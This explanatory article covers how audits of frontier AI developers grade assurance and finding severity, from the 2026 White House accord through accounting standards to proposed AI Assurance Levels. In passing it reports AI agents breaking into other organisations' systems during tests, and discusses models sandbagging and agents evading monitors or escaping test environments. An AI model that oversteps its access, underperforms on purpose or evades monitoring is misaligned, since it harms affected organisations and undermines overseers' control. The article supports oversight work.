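# Assurance levels and significance ratings in audits of frontier AI developers

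## What an audit of an AI developer is and what its report can grade

In an audit, an independent body compares a subject with stated criteria and reports its conclusion to people who have to rely on it. The most familiar kind is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. In 2026 several frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, promised to open their safety work to a similar check. On 29 September senior executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment. Under it, outside auditors would examine each company's safety controls and report to a committee of its board. A control is a procedure or technical safeguard meant to prevent, detect or correct a problem.

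An auditor can include two kinds of grade in the report to help directors decide how much weight to put on it. An assurance level grades the auditor's confidence in the conclusion, and a significance rating grades how serious a particular problem is. Neither grade measures the safety of the AI system, although readers may take it that way.

### Who takes part, and what they examine

An audit has three parties. The developer's management is responsible for what is being examined. The auditor examines it and reports. The intended readers use the report to make a decision, such as whether to release a model, buy a service or write a law. They need an auditor because they cannot check for themselves and have some reason not to take management's word. The National Law Review, a US legal publication, traced the accord to the same principle, familiar from banking and other regulated industries,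 that managers should not be the only people who judge whether their own controls work.

The people responsible for an AI developer's controls and the people who read the audit report can belong to the same company. Directors share an interest in the developer's success, but they do not run the training or the tests, so they depend on what managers tell them. Customers, regulators and the public are outside the company and see the report only if someone shows it to them. The accord does not require a company to publish it.

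An audit can examine a model, a safeguard, a company's practices, or a written claim about any of these. For a model, the auditor might test whether it can complete a fixed list of hacking tasks. For a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, the auditor might measure how often skilled attackers get past it. For a company's practices, the auditor can read its records to check whether it ran every test required before a release by its safety framework, the developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does at each threshold. An audit of a written claim has the narrowest scope, because the auditor only has to determine whether a specific statement by management is true.

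What an auditor can conclude depends heavily on the criteria. No auditor can reach a conclusion on "the model is safe" as it stands, because two people could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether it is safe. An auditor can check a narrower claim, such as "The filter blocked at least 95 per cent of the requests in this test set during September." But a director may care more about how the filter performs in October, or on requests that nobody thought to put in the test set.

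### Evaluations, certificates and internal audits

Audits and evaluations overlap, and people often use the terms interchangeably. The accord refers to an "auditor or evaluator". According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, researchers evaluating an AI system typically give it a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluators test what a system can do, others look for bad behaviour, and others assess a company's safety protocols, which comes close to auditing. But while an evaluator can just report results, an auditor must also say whether they satisfy the criteria.

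SecureBio's work on Astra, an OpenAI model, before its public release is an example of an evaluation. SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and in the end got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio disclosed all this, so a reader can discount the results accordingly. An auditor who wanted to build on the results would have the harder task of deciding whether four days of testing can support a conclusion at all and, if so, how firm that conclusion can be.

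A certification body checks an organisation against a published standard and, if the organisation meets the requirements, issues a certificate that outsiders can rely on without seeing the evidence. An AI developer can, for instance, seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. The certificate would cover the developer's management system, including who is responsible for what, how the company assesses risks, and how it corrects faults. It would not cover how a given model behaves on a given day. Certification bodies carry out audits to reach their decision, but outsiders mostly see whether the organisation passed. The accord sets up no government certification process.

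In an internal audit, the developer's own staff do the auditing. The accord's internal checking team, for example, is to check whether the controls that their colleagues operate work as intended. Employees know the systems and can usually see more than an outside auditor can, but they are paid by the company they are checking. Directors may accept this trade-off, particularly if the team reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks, but customers and regulators have less reason to accept it.

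### Confidence in a conclusion, seriousness of a finding

Assurance is the confidence an auditor intends its conclusion to give readers. It depends on the work behind the conclusion, including how many records the auditor read, whether it ran its own tests or accepted the developer's, and how much of the audited period the evidence covers. Accountants use two grades, limited and reasonable assurance. In limited assurance, the auditor reports only that nothing came to its attention to suggest a material error, meaning one large enough to affect a reader's decision. In reasonable assurance, the auditor affirms that the claim is right in all material respects.

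A significance rating applies to a finding, which is a gap between what the criteria require and what the auditor observed. The rating reflects how likely the gap is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Because the level of assurance applies to a conclusion instead, one report might give a single conclusion at one level of assurance and list a dozen findings with different ratings, or no findings.

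In a hypothetical case, a developer claims that for the past six months its monitoring system watched every AI agent in training and alerted staff whenever an agent tried to reach a computer outside the test environment. An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools instead of only answering questions. An auditor who examines the claim could reach any of four conclusions.

| | Serious finding | Minor finding |
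|---|---|---|
| High confidence | The auditor read all six months of logs and tested the alerts. The monitor was off for three weeks while the most capable model was in training. | The auditor did the same work. Staff closed 2 of 400 alerts a day late. |
| Low confidence | The auditor saw one week of logs and spoke to three engineers. One of them remembered a long outage, which the auditor could not confirm. | The auditor did the same brief work. The written procedure names a manager who has left. |

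Both serious findings deserve the board's attention, but they call for different responses. If the finding rests on the full logs, directors can order a repair and ask what the model did during those three weeks. If it rests on one engineer's memory, they should first demand the rest of the logs. A director who saw only "serious" could not tell which situation the company was in. Seeing only "low confidence" would be worse, because the director might put the report aside.

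An auditor who saw one week of logs, spoke to three engineers and noticed nothing wrong can truthfully issue a clean report, but that report would be weak evidence. In a made-up example, the directors start out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that the claim is materially wrong, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If a thorough examination would catch a material error nine times in ten, a clean report lowers the chance to about 4 per cent (0.03 divided by 0.73). If the brief examination would catch it four times in ten, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 20 per cent (0.18 divided by 0.88). Both auditors could report "no findings". In practice, nobody can give the directors a precise detection rate, and an assurance level is a rough substitute for one.

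An auditor might conclude with high confidence, and with no findings, that a developer followed its safety framework. If the framework allows the company to release models it should hold back, the report is correct but the model is still dangerous. An auditor might also make a serious finding about one safeguard when other safeguards would have stopped the same harm. To judge danger from either grade, a reader has to believe that the criteria cover the risks that matter and that what the auditor saw will still hold once people are using the model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test. He still saw value in the testing, and said there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit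 of some very long-term goal.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Outside audits gained support in 2026 after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during tests. Both companies then said they would expand their work with outside evaluators. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the breaches also helped prompt a wave of state legislation.

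The accord followed on 29 September. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, listed the signatories: President Donald Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Long quotations from the document appear in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, an agency report in an Indian newspaper. Each company commits itself to four layers of controls and audits:

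1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they follow human intentions) during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models must not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
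3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" carries out its own assessment of whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the operating teams and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they identify.

The auditor's question in this scheme is about controls, but the signatories' promise is wider. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, another agency report, quotes their hope of giving each company, its customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". A filter can work as its designers intended and still miss an attack they never imagined, so an auditor could confidently answer yes to the question in the third layer without proving the wider promise.

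The whole accord is voluntary. It creates no legal duty or penalty and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, though Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing some of what it lists, or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told them he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. The signatories did say in the document that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

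The gaps in the accord matter more for auditors than its voluntary status does. The signatories did not settle who qualifies as an independent auditor, what independence requires, how to test, or what a report must contain. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that they also did not provide for a common auditor appointed by the government. The quoted text of the four layers mentions neither a level of assurance nor a rating for findings. One company could therefore hire an auditor to spend a week on a single filter while another commissioned a six-month examination of everything it does, and both could tell their boards that they had kept the commitment. The accord also doesn't specify what a board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem, so it is unclear what effect a "serious" rating would have.

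The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, and they could discuss grading at those meetings. Crowell & Moring warned that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between developers to slow AI work.

On 3 December, the White House announced some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees would aim to meet by that same day to review compliance. The White House described the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety", which is broader and vaguer than assessing whether controls work. A company could also hire its auditor a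 month before it has to have even minimum standards for the controls under audit. Until those standards exist, the auditor and the developer would have to agree on what counts as a control that works.

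## The accounting profession's case for limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants already have rules for agreeing with a company on what to check and then reporting the result to others. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes these rules for accountants worldwide. Audits of accounts have their own standards, but for most other subjects auditors use the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). It covers checks such as whether a sustainability report is accurate, whether a company complies with a law, or whether a hospital's emergency department gives value for money. National bodies adopt and update the text, as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants did in its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022).

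Every conclusion under this standard provides either limited or reasonable assurance. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has close equivalents in the United States, where a review gives limited assurance and an examination gives reasonable assurance.

Those who want AI audits to use limited and reasonable assurance argue that both grades can apply to non-financial subjects, and that the accounting profession already has rules on ethics, evidence and quality control to support them. The National Law Review's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* quotes the claim that accountants bring "well-established processes, professional standards and tools". A public comment letter to California's privacy agency, the CPPA, adds that common reporting standards make conclusions consistent and easy to follow. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned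 to meet growing demand for AI assurance* cites a joint report that called the profession ideally placed for the work but acknowledged challenges that would affect how quickly firms took it up. The profession would profit from this work, so its opinion of its own suitability is weak evidence, and it is more useful to examine what the standard would require an auditor to do at an AI developer.

Suppose a developer's management states that its monitoring covered all internal agent sessions from July through September. A session is one run of an AI agent, and the developer ran about 40,000 of them that quarter.

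### Accepting the engagement

Before taking the job, the auditor has to be independent of the developer, have a competent team and expect to get the evidence it needs. The auditor need not be an accountant, but anyone who claims to follow the standard must meet ethical and quality-control rules at least as demanding as the profession's. The partner in charge has to know enough about the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. AI security specialists can do much of the work, but the partner remains responsible. An engineer who helped produce the developer's coverage figures would be a poor choice of specialist, because there may be no safeguard that would make that person objective.

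The developer might refuse to show the auditor any logs from its most secret project. If the auditor believes the refusal would prevent it from reaching a conclusion, it must decline the engagement unless the law requires it to accept.

The requirements at this stage are only slightly looser for a limited engagement. The auditor still needs a subject it can measure consistently, and must expect the work to raise readers' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. The IAASB notes that in some cases a wrong conclusion would harm readers so much that only reasonable assurance is worth having. A director could plausibly count the monitoring of highly capable agents among these cases.

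The auditor also can't switch from reasonable to limited assurance partway through because the evidence for reasonable assurance wasn't there. This rule matters for audits of AI developers, where auditors may well not find enough evidence. Without it, they could describe any audit that went badly as a limited assurance audit.

US accountants may have less choice, because the AICPA does not allow reviews of internal control. An accountant who assesses whether a developer's controls operate as intended, which is the accord's question, would probably have to do a full examination.

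### Suitable criteria

Management's claim is not ready to audit, because "covered", "internal" and "session" could each mean several things. The developer might define a session as any run in which a model can use software tools on the developer's own computers. It might count a session as covered if the monitor received the full record within five minutes and was able to alert staff. Under the standard, the auditor has to test such criteria for five qualities:

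- Relevant criteria help readers make a decision. The five-minute limit matters to a director because a late alert may not stop an agent in time.
- Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably change that decision. These definitions do not address whether anyone responded to the alerts, which directors might want to know.
- Reliable criteria lead different auditors to similar answers in similar circumstances. "Appropriate monitoring" would fail.
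- Neutral criteria do not tilt the answer. If the developer left out its research team's experimental sessions, it might remove the ones most likely to escape the monitor.
- Understandable criteria make sense to the people who will read the report, including directors who have never seen an agent log.

These requirements also apply to limited assurance, so criteria that are too vague for reasonable assurance are too vague for limited assurance as well. But the auditor can narrow the subject. For example, if the developer can define coverage but not a proper response to an alert, the auditor can report on coverage alone and state that it did not examine the response.

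### Materiality, risk and evidence

Whether an error is material depends on more than its size. Suppose the monitor missed 200 of the 40,000 sessions, or 0.5 per cent. Directors may not care if a small model was summarising documents in all 200, but they may care a great deal about a single missed session in which the developer's most capable model had internet access. The auditor therefore has to consider which sessions the monitor missed as well as how many, and small gaps can add up to a material one.

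The same judgement comes up when an auditor checks a whole set of rules. The IAASB's example is an organisation that complied with nine provisions of a law but broke one. The auditor has to weigh how important the broken provision is and how it relates to the others. A developer that kept nine of the ten commitments in its safety framework would present the same problem.

Materiality is the same for limited and reasonable assurance because it depends on what readers need to know, not on how thoroughly the auditor checks. An auditor giving limited assurance is more likely to miss an error but may not accept larger errors. The two kinds of engagement differ in how the auditor looks for errors.

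| Stage | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | The auditor considers how the developer worked out its coverage and identifies where gaps are likely, such as newly installed computers. | The auditor also assesses the risks themselves. It studies the checks behind the coverage figure and confirms, by more than interviews, that staff put them in place. |
| Choosing procedures | The auditor may rely mostly on interviews and comparisons of totals, such as monthly session counts. | The auditor traces individual sessions through the system. If it relies on the developer's checks, it tests whether they worked during the quarter. |
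| Meeting a warning sign | The auditor does extra work until it can say that a material error is unlikely or that there is one. | The auditor revises its view of the risks and changes its plan to match. |
| Describing the work | The report gives more detail on what the auditor did and warns that the assurance is substantially lower. | The report usually gives a shorter summary. |

An auditor giving limited assurance may look in fewer places, but it still has to pursue any sign of a problem it comes across, such as an engineer mentioning an outage. If it cannot settle the matter, it cannot give a clean conclusion.

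The list an auditor samples from can matter more than the size of the sample. A sample from the monitor's log would never reveal a missing session, because every session in that log reached the monitor. The auditor needs to sample from a separate list, perhaps the records of the scheduling software that starts each job, and check whether each sampled session appears in the monitor's log. If one per cent of sessions were missing from the log at random, a sample of 60 would have about a 45 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁶⁰), and a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance.

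Monitoring gaps are often not random, though. One broken connection can hide every session on a group of machines for a week. The auditor would do better to compare the two complete lists by computer, which might cost less than checking 300 sessions by hand. Then even a limited engagement could cover all 40,000 sessions, and the extra work for reasonable assurance would be testing the lists, for instance by comparing the scheduler's records with the electricity or computing time the machines used.

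The auditor has to judge both the quantity and the quality of its evidence, and more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Records from outside the company are generally more reliable than internal ones, and what the auditor observes is better evidence than what an employee describes. Management must also confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. The auditor needs this confirmation but can't base a conclusion on it alone. It can use the work of the developer's internal checking team after assessing the team's competence and whether its position in the company lets it be objective. It should also avoid telling the developer exactly what it will test and when, because staff could prepare.

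All this evidence concerns July to September. The auditor does not conclude whether the monitoring will work in October, and a developer that trains a new model that month may have a different system to monitor.

### Engagement risk

Engagement risk is the chance that an auditor gives a clean conclusion on a claim that is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor has to reduce it to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor may accept more of it. The risk has three parts:

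- Inherent risk is the chance that the claim contains a material error before anyone checks it. It is high if teams can start agents on many different systems.
- Control risk is the chance that the developer's own checks fail to prevent or correct the error.
- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it. The auditor directly influences only this part.

Auditors often relate the three with a formula:

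engagement risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

If inherent risk is 60 per cent and control risk is 50 per cent, there is a 30 per cent chance that the claim is materially wrong when it reaches the auditor. A thorough auditor who misses one error in ten would bring engagement risk to 3 per cent, while one who does a brief check and misses six in ten would leave it at 18 per cent.

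These figures apply before the audit. A clean report rules out the cases in which the auditor caught an error, so a director who has one should put the chance slightly higher, at about 4 or 20 per cent.

Auditors can also plan their work by solving the formula for detection risk. If the starting point is 30 per cent and the auditor wants an engagement risk of 5 per cent, detection risk can be no higher than about 17 per cent. If the auditor trusts the developer's checks and puts control risk at 10 per cent, the starting point falls to 6 per cent and detection risk can be as high as 83 per cent, which means doing hardly any testing. But if control risk was really 50 per cent, the true engagement risk is 25 per cent. To prevent this mistake, the standard requires an auditor seeking reasonable assurance who relies on the developer's checks to gather evidence that they worked. Even for limited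 assurance, an auditor who sees no likely source of error must still do enough work to give readers meaningful confidence.

The formula also has inputs that nobody can measure. The IAASB lists the three parts without multiplying them and treats the assessment as a matter of professional judgement. The parts are also not independent. If staff forgot to register a group of new computers, the monitor, the internal check and the auditor's list of sessions could all miss them, and multiplying three separately estimated risks would give far too low a number. Control risk is also awkward to define when the claim is itself about a control, as it is with monitoring. In this example, it has to refer to the checks on the coverage figure, not the monitor.

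The formula helps auditors decide where to look, but it is unsuitable for putting a percentage in the report. That leaves two ranked grades, limited and reasonable assurance, with no fixed distance between them. Limited assurance covers an especially wide range, from just above trivial to just below reasonable, so two developers could both receive it after very different amounts of work. The IAASB's remedy is the detailed summary of procedures, which works only if directors read it. The proposal for four AI Assurance Levels is partly meant to put more of that information into the grade.

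### How the conclusion reads

If the auditor found no material error, its conclusion with reasonable assurance could read:

> In our opinion, the developer's statement that its monitoring covered all internal agent sessions in the quarter is, in all material respects, fairly stated.

With limited assurance, it could read:

> Based on the work we describe in this report, nothing came to our attention that caused us to believe that the developer's statement that its monitoring covered all internal agent sessions in the quarter is not fairly stated, in all material respects.

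The double negative is deliberate, because the auditor is not vouching for the statement. Whether readers notice the difference is another matter.

When the auditor cannot give a clean conclusion, it has three alternatives. A qualified conclusion is for a material problem that affects only part of the claim:

> In our opinion, except for the gap we describe below, the developer's statement is fairly stated in all material respects. From 4 to 11 August, one group of research computers sent no records to the monitor. About 600 of the quarter's 40,000 sessions ran on those computers.

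An adverse conclusion is for an error so widespread that an exception would not be enough:

> The monitor received no records of sessions that ran at night, which were more than a third of the total. The developer's statement is therefore not fairly stated.

A disclaimer means that the auditor reaches no conclusion, because the missing evidence could conceal an error of that kind:

> The developer had deleted its scheduling records before we began, and we found no other complete list of sessions. We could not obtain enough evidence to form a conclusion on the developer's statement, and we do not express one.

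Missing evidence can also lead to a qualified conclusion if it affects only one part of the claim. In serious cases the auditor may withdraw, where the law allows. Disclaimers, qualified conclusions and withdrawal are all available under both limited and reasonable assurance. The disclaimer does not prove that monitoring failed, since somebody may have deleted the records by accident. But the director still knows nothing about 40,000 sessions and has good reason to ask why the records are gone.

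These conclusions don't measure how dangerous the problem was. The auditor could use the same "except for" whether the agents did nothing unusual during the August gap or broke into another company's network. An auditor can add findings and recommendations to a longer report if it keeps them separate from the conclusion. The standard has no scale for rating them, so a board that wants significance ratings would have to request those ratings.

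### The profession's move into AI

Accounting firms already sell AI services. PwC offers "Assurance for AI" and says boards, regulators, customers and the public want the confidence it provides. In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. The partners called it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

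Half of the offering is a SOC 2 examination, which many technology companies already buy to reassure their customers. In it, an accountant examines a service provider's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. Because it is an examination, the accountant's opinion provides reasonable assurance.

The other half is certification to AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for AI agents. An outside auditor reviews an agent's code, configuration and logs while AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of hostile prompts, according to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits against the standard. Schellman (2026), another audit firm, says AIUC then issues the certificate and repeats its tests every quarter. The Cloud Security Alliance says most assessments take four to eight weeks. In August KPMG had one of its own AI systems certified, joining software companies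 such as Harvey and Cursor.

Quarterly retesting partly makes up for the fact that an audit opinion does not cover the future. A company can change its agent the day after a test, but the next test is never more than about three months away. However, the AIUC-1 certificate carries neither limited nor reasonable assurance. A buyer of the joint offering gets an opinion with reasonable assurance about the SOC 2 controls and a separate certificate about the agent. It would be a mistake to assume that the opinion's level of assurance also applies to the certificate.

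The offering also fits companies that sell or use agents better than it fits frontier developers. A developer's board could learn from a SOC 2 opinion whether the company restricts access to its systems properly, but the five SOC 2 categories were not made for deciding whether a model in training could help someone build a biological weapon. The AICPA has proposed new criteria and is taking comments on them until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November it also proposed changes to how companies describe their systems in these reports (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI, but a criterion about how a company manages its AI tools would be very different from one about dangerous capabilities.

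AIUC has several roles that accountants would normally want to keep apart. Its staff help a client find and fix gaps before the assessment, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. AIUC then tests the agent and issues the certificate, and it also accredits the outside auditors. That creates a self-review threat, the risk that people will judge work they helped to produce too leniently. The outside auditor's evidence reduces the threat but does not remove it, because AIUC still decides whether to certify.

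Accounting firms also issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which cover how an organisation manages AI. AARC-360, a US accounting firm, announced in *AARC 360 Earns ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification Body Status* (2026) that it was accredited in January 2026 to issue them. The certificates don't show how confident the auditor was or how well a developer met the requirements, so a developer that barely met them could hold the same certificate as one that far exceeded them. ISAE 3000, by contrast, allows an auditor to use a symbol to convey a conclusion only if a written report is readily available with it.

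Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, made the profession's case against the White House accord in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune (Desai, 2026). She criticised the signatories for leaving auditors' qualifications and independence undefined, and called for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and independent review of the assessors' work. She also wrote that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have expertise the other lacks, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

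Schellman sells the services that these rules would favour. It describes itself as the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1 and the first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier accredited by ANAB, a US accreditation body. Stricter entry requirements could bring it customers and keep out competitors, including small research groups that know more about AI models than accountants do. Desai's point about the accord is still right, and anyone can check it against the text. The remedy is more open to question. Desai called the AICPA and AIUC offering a promising step, but she also wrote that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if it helped design the controls under review, and AIUC comes close to doing that when it helps companies fix gaps.

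### Criteria that the developer wrote

Much of an auditor's work at a frontier developer could be checking whether the company followed its own safety framework. Critics object that the framework cannot be a suitable criterion, because a company can write rules it is sure to meet.

Under ISAE 3000, auditors may use criteria that a company designed for a single engagement. They can normally presume that criteria are suitable if a law sets them or a recognised expert body develops them openly. The EU Digital Services Act, for example, sets legal duties against which auditors check large online platforms. A company's own criteria get no such presumption, so the auditor has to test them for the five qualities and reject them if the resulting report would mislead its readers. The report must also identify the criteria, so that readers can find out where they came from.

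A typical framework would probably be suitable for audit in some places and not in others. An auditor could check the commitment "We test every model for hacking ability before release" once the developer has specified the tests, but two competent auditors could disagree about every safeguard under "We apply safeguards appropriate to the risk." If the framework omits the risk of agents escaping their test environment, the auditor could still confirm that the developer ran all the tests the framework requires. However, the auditor should not use that framework to assess a claim that the developer manages all serious risks, because the criteria would be incomplete.

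Developers might ask for audits of only the parts they do well. The IAASB raises a similar problem with sustainability reports, where a company might want an auditor to confirm the results of a few good programmes and say nothing about more important ones with worse results. The auditor is supposed to consider what the company left out before accepting the work. A developer could also loosen its framework halfway through the quarter. The auditor would then need to name the version it used and tell readers about the change, because a clean conclusion could otherwise hide it.

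This answers the objection well as long as the claim stays narrow. An auditor can give reasonable assurance that a developer did what it said it would do, which is worth knowing about a company that makes public promises. But the answer holds only if the auditor is willing to tell a paying client that its framework is too vague or leaves out too much. The standard gives the auditor grounds to refuse, though the decision is still mostly a matter of judgement.

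The people who will rely on the report can make part of that decision instead of the auditor and the managers. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to serve a real purpose if its intended readers helped choose the criteria. A developer's board committee could do this before the audit begins by setting the definitions and adding risks that management left out of the framework. Customers and the public would still have no say. The committee may also act too late, because the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before their committees aim to meet.

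## The case for assurance levels made for AI developers

An auditor who spends a week reading documents and one who spends three months inside a company can both give limited assurance. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and 47 co-authors proposed a scale that would distinguish the two. It has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), from a few weeks of testing at AAL-1 to continuous inspection at AAL-4, and readers have to take less on the developer's word at each higher level.

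The proposal came out with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit that Brundage co-founded to promote outside audits of frontier developers. AVERI is a think tank, and Brundage told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that it did not want to conduct audits itself. However, Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* mentions plans for some pilot audits with companies. AVERI staff also helped write AEF-1, the standard that sets minimum conditions for evaluations.

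At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, the investor Geoff Ralston, AIUC (which certifies and insures AI agents), and some current and former employees of frontier developers, none of them executives. Brundage wrote that no donor provides most of the money, and that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered free use of their models. AVERI has less to gain from audit fees than an accounting firm. But AIUC would benefit if customers came to expect audits, and AVERI needs developers to cooperate with its pilots.

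### Why the level depends on access and time

Readers of an audit report want to know how likely the conclusion is to be wrong. Auditors can't measure that, but they can report what they saw and how long they looked. Brundage and his co-authors based their scale largely on those facts, because access and time limit what any auditor can find. An auditor who can only send requests to a model and read its answers will not discover a second model the developer never mentioned. Three weeks of testing in March can't show whether staff still followed the release rules in June.

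The paper also borrows financial auditing's distinction between error and fraud. A developer commits an error if it miscounts its test results, and fraud if it gives the auditor a safer version of the model than customers get. Financial audits have a weak record of catching fraud, so the paper argues that an AI audit should either state openly that it excludes some kinds of deception or get unusually deep access. AAL-1 and AAL-2 largely assume that the developer is honest, while at AAL-3 and AAL-4 the auditor tries not to rely on that assumption.

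A high level is not a sign of good news. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

### Why the authors want to audit the whole company

An auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the risk that the company creates. The authors describe four ways this can happen:

- A developer has many models and versions at once. The auditor may test the public chatbot while staff use an internal version that can reach more of the company's systems.
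- The developer may change a system without touching the model, for example by giving it a new tool or loosening a filter.
- Safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still help with it as part of an agent that works through many small steps.
- A company may protect its public products well and its model weights badly. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters.

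The authors include information security in a safety audit partly because of the risk of theft. They note that at least two frontier developers have already had AI research secrets stolen.

To catch problems like these, an auditor would have to examine the models, the computing hardware and how the developer makes decisions. The hardware matters because a large training run takes up many chips for a long time. If a developer can't account for a big share of its computing time, it may have a model that the auditor hasn't seen, or managers may not know what their staff are running.

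The argument for looking beyond public products has become stronger since January. The break-ins that built support for outside audits happened during the companies' own tests, which an auditor of the public chatbot would have had no reason to examine. It is less clear how an auditor would reach one conclusion about a whole company, and the paper acknowledges that nobody yet has a standard way to combine the evidence.

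### AAL-1 and AAL-2

AAL-1, or limited assurance, covers one AI system and usually takes a few weeks, though it can take a few months. The auditor tests several versions of the model through an API, the interface that lets outside software send requests to the model. The auditor can also turn off the filters to see how the model behaves without them, and can read the model's written reasoning. The company provides an organisation chart, an overview of its safeguards, interviews with key staff, and signed statements on matters such as how it trained the model. The auditor largely trusts those statements without checking them.

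An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, or a glaring conflict between the company's policies and its documents. It cannot rule out that the developer is deliberately concealing something, that the model has abilities only more sophisticated testing would bring out, or that the model is sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on a test than it could). For example, an auditor at AAL-1 could conclude that three weeks of API testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such a conclusion goes out of date quickly and reveals little about the rest of the company.

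An audit at AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months and covers one or more systems and the company's wider practices. The auditor gets partial, or grey-box, access to the models' internals. It also gets samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, reports of past incidents, and the developer's unredacted safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. It interviews safety, security, policy and product staff and compares their accounts with release checklists and records of decisions. It reruns a sample of the developer's own tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use.

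The auditor now relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly. It can catch carelessness, rules that staff ignore, and cherry-picked test results. It also looks for sandbagging. But it still assumes that the parts it sampled resemble the rest and that the developer isn't actively deceiving it, so it can't rule out a secret training run or a long-running cover-up. It might conclude that it reproduced the developer's tests of dangerous abilities and that staff followed the release rules for one launch.

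### AAL-3 and AAL-4

At AAL-3, or high assurance, the audit becomes continuous oversight for several years, and someone other than the developer has to pay for it. Everything the company does is in scope by default. The auditors get the training data and white-box access to the models, which lets them inspect the weights and inner workings. They can interview all relevant staff, read internal messages about safety, and review major training runs and releases as they happen. Monitoring software alerts them when a system changes, and a material change automatically invalidates any earlier certification.

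Auditors with this much access could catch most deliberate concealment, including a major secret training run if the records of computing use are good enough. They could report that they saw every major run and that the records rule out another above an agreed size. They still have to trust that the monitoring works, that nobody has tampered with the hardware supply, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. The authors accept that a reader who expects the developer to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

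AAL-4, or very high assurance, is meant to let auditors confirm that a developer has kept to agreed limits even if it has been trying to evade them. The authors took the idea from arms control and suggest that it might one day support a safety agreement between the United States and China. Several independently chosen teams would inspect sites at short notice, destructively test hardware samples for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who report hidden computing power. Cryptographic records would reveal any changes to the logs. The auditors could expose fairly small secret training runs, as well as copies of a model with its safeguards removed. They would still have to assume that nobody has invented a completely new way to evade inspection and that well-studied encryption has no unknown flaw.

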